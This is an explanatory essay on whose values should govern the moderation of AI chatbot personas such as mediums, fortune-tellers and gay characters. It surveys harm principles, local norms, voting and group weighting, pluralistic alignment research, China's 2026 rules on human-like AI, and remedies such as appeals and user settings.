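Annotators may disagree about whether a platform should restrict a fortune-teller persona that claims to carry messages from the dead but does not ask users for money or discourage them from seeing a doctor. Better experiments could establish how often a persona does either of those things, but they could not settle this disagreement, so the platform has to decide whose judgment to follow. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed a minimum standard for everyone, deference to local norms, fair procedures for choosing principles, and AI systems that represent several sets of values at once.

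### A floor for everyone

The position paper *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that AI should meet an objective minimum standard everywhere and adapt to people's values only above that standard. Its reason is that preferences can be coherent and locally legitimate and still damage the society that holds them.

One candidate for a minimum standard is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. A platform that applied it would stop a fortune-teller persona from telling a diabetic user to give up insulin, but would allow a palm-reader persona. The principle is less helpful when people disagree about what counts as harm. Someone who believes in curses may think a persona that casts one endangers a real person, and further study of the persona's conduct won't settle whether it does.

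*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses human rights as a possible "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same rights for different reasons. Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, points out that rights against being harmed, such as protection from violence, have wide support but settle few cases, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. For example, a right to health care might justify making a healer persona recommend a doctor, while protection from violence would not.

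There is little consensus about some of the most disputed personas, such as gay characters. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights does not mention sexual orientation, and many governments deny that it protects gay people. A platform would keep gay characters if it restricted only what every tradition condemns, but it might not if it protected only what every tradition accepts.

Published AI principles do not settle this question. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differed widely on what those principles mean. Authors from Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented.

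### Local norms

A platform could instead apply the norms of the place where people use a persona. In *Enhancing Content Moderation with Culturally-Aware Models*, Chan, Redondo García and colleagues (2023) argue that global rules overlook local differences in humour, language and attitudes to sex. The team, mostly from Spotify, trained a separate moderation model for each of ten markets. Each model first learned to summarise up to 50,000 recent articles from the market's 50 most popular news sources. It then learned to generate the explanations moderators gave for their decisions on podcast extracts, and finally to predict whether an extract broke the rules.

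Models trained on a market's own news generally did best on that market's podcasts. But the researchers could test this only for Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, where they had enough examples of rule-breaking. These countries are all wealthy and mainly English-speaking, so comparing them is a weak test of cultural difference. All ten models also beat a version with no news training, so some of the improvement may have come from training on more recent text.

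In *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024), seven undergraduates for each of 11 cultures, defined by language, voted on whether questions were culturally harmful. A majority of four could therefore decide what was harmful for all Arabic speakers. The students saw only questions that GPT-4 and Perspective API had already rated as harmful, so they might never have seen a question that offended people in just one culture.

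Banerjee and colleagues themselves rely on something like a universal standard. One example they give of a "general harm", which can affect many cultures, is a question about stopping gay couples from exploiting the adoption system. A local panel might see nothing wrong with that question in a country where most people oppose adoption by gay couples.

### When the local majority is hostile

The gay character is the hardest case for local norms. In a hypothetical example, a platform lists a gay man who chats about dating and breaks no rule. Worldwide, 30% of annotators call him harmful, but in one country 80% do. If the platform follows the majority of a worldwide panel, he stays available everywhere. If it switches to local panels, it removes him in that country, where gay users may have few other people to talk to. The same thing will happen wherever most local annotators call him harmful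 and most annotators worldwide do not. Local panels can also loosen restrictions, for example by restoring a palm reader in South Africa whom a worldwide panel had removed.

A moral relativist would reply that nobody can judge the country's norms from a neutral position. The worldwide panel is also a majority, though a more distant one. If most of its members had come from hostile countries, it would have removed the character in Sweden too. Relativists can also argue that outsiders who impose a rule rarely have to live with its effects, and they can point to the record of global rules. Chan and colleagues cite research which found that content moderation often favours Western norms and marginalises users in the Global South.

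This is a good argument against trusting outsiders, but a weaker one for trusting the local majority. If norms are valid only within a culture, then the norm that outsiders should not interfere is valid only in cultures that accept it. Gabriel rejects a relativism he calls "naive", which would accept any society's idea of justice. He argues that some oppressive practices call for limits on technology even where most people support those practices.

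The relativist also has to say whose norms count as the culture's norms. Gay people in the hostile country are part of its culture too, and their friends and families may see the character differently from the majority. Chan and colleagues' training method would tend to miss such people because it draws on a culture's most popular news. Deferring to smaller communities doesn't solve the problem, since they have minorities too.

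*Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of safety ratings for AI-generated images, shows that the level of agreement found within a group can depend on how researchers define the group. It uses a score that is above 1 when members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. Generation Z raters as a whole scored only 1.03, but Black raters of that generation scored 1.38 and White raters 1.19.

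### Fair procedures

Gabriel thinks developers should ask how people who disagree about morality could choose principles fairly, rather than look for the true moral theory. He argues that even someone who had found that theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into AI would impose it on people who disagreed.

One procedure is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people imagine choosing principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone choosing rules for personas behind the veil might turn out to be a grieving widow, a practising medium or a gay man in a hostile country. That person would want protection from fraud but would not want a platform to remove harmless characters because of who those characters are. The thought experiment therefore supports rules about conduct. It does not determine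 how many harmless personas a platform may remove to stop one fraud, because that depends on how much risk the chooser will accept.

Another procedure is a vote. Gabriel notes that voting can make a principle legitimate, because people have actually endorsed it. But the theory of voting has shown since the eighteenth century that majorities can contradict themselves. Take three groups of equal size that must decide what to do about a medium persona:

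| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Remove it | Add a warning | Leave it alone |
| Moderates | Add a warning | Leave it alone | Remove it |
| Believers | Leave it alone | Remove it | Add a warning |

The believers would rather have the persona removed than see their religion carry a warning label. Two-thirds of voters prefer removal to a warning, two-thirds prefer a warning to leaving the persona alone, and two-thirds prefer leaving it alone to removal. If the platform has people vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

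*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* raises a different objection, that a fair process can end up endorsing values that fall below the floor if the people who take part hold them. Gabriel accepts that whole societies have been wrong about serious injustices, and wants any process to allow for the possibility that people today are making similar mistakes.

### Two ways to count the same votes

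Even a simple yes-or-no vote can go either way, depending on how the platform weights groups. Suppose that 100 raters judge a medium persona. Seventy belong to group A and 30 to group B, the community in which such mediums practise. If 80% of A and 10% of B call the persona dangerous, the two usual methods disagree:

pooled votes: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%

equal weight for each group: (80% + 10%) / 2 = 45%

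At a 50% threshold, pooling restricts the persona and equal weighting allows it. Suppose the same raters also judge a comic character who caricatures group B, and 20% of A and 90% of B find it harmful. Pooling gives 41% and allows the caricature, while equal weighting gives 55% and restricts it.

| Rule | Medium | Caricature |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all votes | Restrict (59%) | Allow (41%) |
| Give each group equal weight | Allow (45%) | Restrict (55%) |
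| Restrict only if both groups have a majority for it | Allow | Allow |
| Restrict if either group has a majority for it | Restrict | Restrict |

Equal weighting gives group B the result it wants in both votes, even though it looks like a compromise. If w is group B's share of the total weight, the result in percentage points is 80 − 70w for the medium and 20 + 70w for the caricature. Both equal 50 when w is 3/7, or about 43%, so group A wins both votes if B's share is smaller than that, and B wins both if it is larger.

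B is worth listening to in these cases because its members know more about what mediums do and are the people the caricature demeans. But these reasons don't prove that B is right. The three members who called the medium persona dangerous may be the ones who have lost money to a medium, and if the persona does cheat users, a result of 45% is no reason to keep it.

The result also depends on who defines the groups. If the platform splits A into two equal groups with the same opinions, B's weight falls to a third. The medium is then restricted again, because 57% of the weighted vote favors restricting it, and the caricature is allowed, because only 43% favors restricting it.

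A majority label also hides how close the vote was. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined this in HateXplain, a dataset where three annotators labelled each post. Its results suggest that models trained on majority labels become overconfident about posts where annotators disagreed about whether the language was hateful or merely offensive. The study covers one dataset and one family of models, and a two-to-one split may only mean that one annotator misread the post.

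### Pluralistic alignment

Some AI researchers would rather not reduce disagreement to a single answer. They favor pluralistic alignment, which means designing AI to respect differing values instead of one averaged set. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it.

An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, such as safety rules. If a moderator asked whether the medium persona is dangerous, the model would explain both the sceptic's worry about fraud and the believer's view that talking to the dead is ordinary. This could help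 the moderator understand a dispute, but the moderator must still decide whether the persona stays.

A steerable model answers from whatever cultural, philosophical or political perspective someone specifies. A platform could have one LLM judge assess the medium as a South African Pentecostal would, and then as a Swedish atheist would. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories like these can flatten people into stereotypes. Someone also has to decide which perspectives the model may adopt, which again raises the question of whose judgment to follow.

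A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. An LLM judge that matched the 100 raters would call the medium dangerous 59% of the time, so the same persona might pass one check and fail an identical one. Matching a population this way is useful for simulating a survey but a poor way to moderate. Sorensen and colleagues say that such randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control. They also point out that the model would repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that a global chatbot has no obvious population to match.

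*VITAL* (2025) compared ways of making models pluralistic about health questions. Prompting alone covered more of the relevant values than Modular Pluralism, which combines a general model with others trained to represent particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that lets even a small model present several viewpoints by itself. None of these methods determines which viewpoints should be included.

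*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review published in October 2026, argues that covering many viewpoints is worthwhile only if people actually hold them or consider them defensible, and that which viewpoints make the list depends on who proposed and judged them. It also recommends checking automated judges against people, especially on perspectives unfamiliar to the judge. For example, a judge trained on few texts by believers in ancestral spirits might drop their view as unreasonable or invent a version they would not recognise.

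Others doubt the whole approach. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that the three forms say too little about how groups organise and contest values, or about how power affects whose values count. Its own proposals have not yet been tested. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) criticises researchers for focusing on making a single AI represent everyone. For personas, one alternative is many platforms with different rules, so that a community that wants personas that act as mediums can host them, though this favours communities that can afford to run a platform.

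### China's rules on human-like AI

China has settled many of these questions by law. Its rules on human-like AI, in force since July, cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide to the final text by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists what providers must and must not do.

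Several provisions concern conduct. Providers may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, which would cover a fortune-teller persona that charges to lift a curse. If a provider detects that a user is suffering a major loss of property, it must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. People in Stockholm and Durban might well accept both rules.

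Other provisions depend on the state's own norms. The final text keeps the draft's ban on "illegal religious activities", bans content that violates "socialist core values" and requires providers to respect social morality. The rules define none of these terms, so the creator of a Bazi master can't tell from the text whether the persona is legal. The final text drops the draft's ban on simulating the relatives of elderly users, so an elderly widow can still talk to a persona modelled on her late husband. The ban on virtual relatives now applies only to minors, who are also barred from having virtual partners.

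The official reason for the rules is emotional dependency. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to talk only to AI. The survey cannot show that chatbots caused this, because children who already avoid people may be drawn to chatbots. It also doesn't support the clauses on religion and socialist values, which would need a different justification.

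Companies removed more than the rules required. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features of their chatbots Doubao and Qianwen on the day the rules took effect. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), users had built characters with these features for language learning, scenario writing and role-play. The law exempts educational services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so some of the removed characters were probably legal.

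Fear of punishment may explain part of this. The largest fine is only 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, but the authorities can also order a provider to shut down a service. Vague terms make it hard for a company to know which characters are safe to keep, and removing all of them is simpler than checking each one. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, quote an industry observer who thought the companies also wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. ByteDance did not abandon characters altogether, and it gave Doubao's users three months to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang.

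Ma and Zhang found that users of the social network Weibo disagreed about the shutdown, and some objected that they would lose long-standing companions, so these rules should not be treated simply as an expression of Chinese culture. Gabriel's argument against naive relativism applies to governments as well as majorities. He denies that governing a territory is enough to give someone the right to decide how people use AI there.

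### Remedies and their costs

A platform has to act before philosophers agree, but it can reduce the harm from wrong or one-sided judgments. Given the measured differences between countries, the most obvious step is to recruit annotators from more cultures. This makes blind spots less likely, but *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) warns that such feedback is very expensive to collect, often more so than having raters follow written guidelines. The paper proposes selecting, from every group, the raters whose scores respond most to how severe the content is. This could remove careless raters, but if the platform measures severity by what the whole crowd thinks, a careful rater from an unusual culture can look careless too. The paper therefore recommends checking whether a group's low scores reflect a different idea of safety.

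More annotators also give a platform more disagreement to handle, which publishing the results by group would at least make visible. A creator who learns that 80% of group A and 10% of group B called a persona dangerous knows much more than one who sees only the label "harmful". The platform could also send such cases to human moderators instead of an automated filter. Reporting the split takes little extra work once the ratings exist, but the percentages are unreliable when groups are small.

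Judging conduct instead of identity addresses the cause of the fortune-teller's problem, because nobody would need to settle whether the dead can speak. But it is slower than running a classifier on a character's traits, and a new persona could harm someone before the platform had any evidence, unless moderators tested it before listing it.

A conduct rule works less well for the caricature of group B, because the character may be friendly and honest with every user while the harm lies in how it portrays other people. A platform could count demeaning a group as conduct, but annotators would then have to decide what is demeaning, which is what groups A and B disagree about. In such cases it makes sense to give more weight to the judgments of the people portrayed, though they will sometimes disagree among themselves.

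Warnings are milder than removal, but they still imply a judgment. If a platform labels every medium persona "may be deceptive" but no priest persona, people who believe in mediums have reason to feel that it has ranked their religion below another. A more neutral label would state what the persona does, such as "claims to speak for the dead".

User settings avoid some disputes, because neighbours who disagree about mediums don't need a common rule if each can choose whether to see them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts such personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism. But the platform must still choose the default, which many users will never change. Settings also don't help members of B who object to other people enjoying the caricature.

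Parental controls can give a hostile parent the same power over a child that a hostile majority has over a minority. China's rules require providers to let guardians block particular characters for children. A parent could use this to block a persona that insults a 13-year-old, or a gay character who was the only one the child felt able to talk to. Platforms have good reasons to let parents control what young children see, but the case for an unlimited veto is weaker for a 17-year-old. A platform could let parents of older teenagers block characters for behavior, such as sexual or violent talk, but not for their identity, such as being gay.

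Appeals can correct mistakes that every other remedy has missed. China's rules require providers to offer a convenient way to complain, publish a procedure and deadlines, and report the outcome. They do not require an independent body to hear the complaint. An appeal about one character is also of little use when a company has withdrawn all its characters.

Appeals also favor people who know how to use them. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 30 personas made by members of A and 30 made by members of B, and restores every one whose creator appeals. If 20 creators in A appeal but only five in B do, 10 of A's personas stay banned compared with 25 of B's, even though the platform made the same number of errors with each group. A platform could avoid this by reviewing a random sample of removals from each group, whether or not anyone appeals, and by restoring similar personas when one appeal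 reveals a faulty rule.
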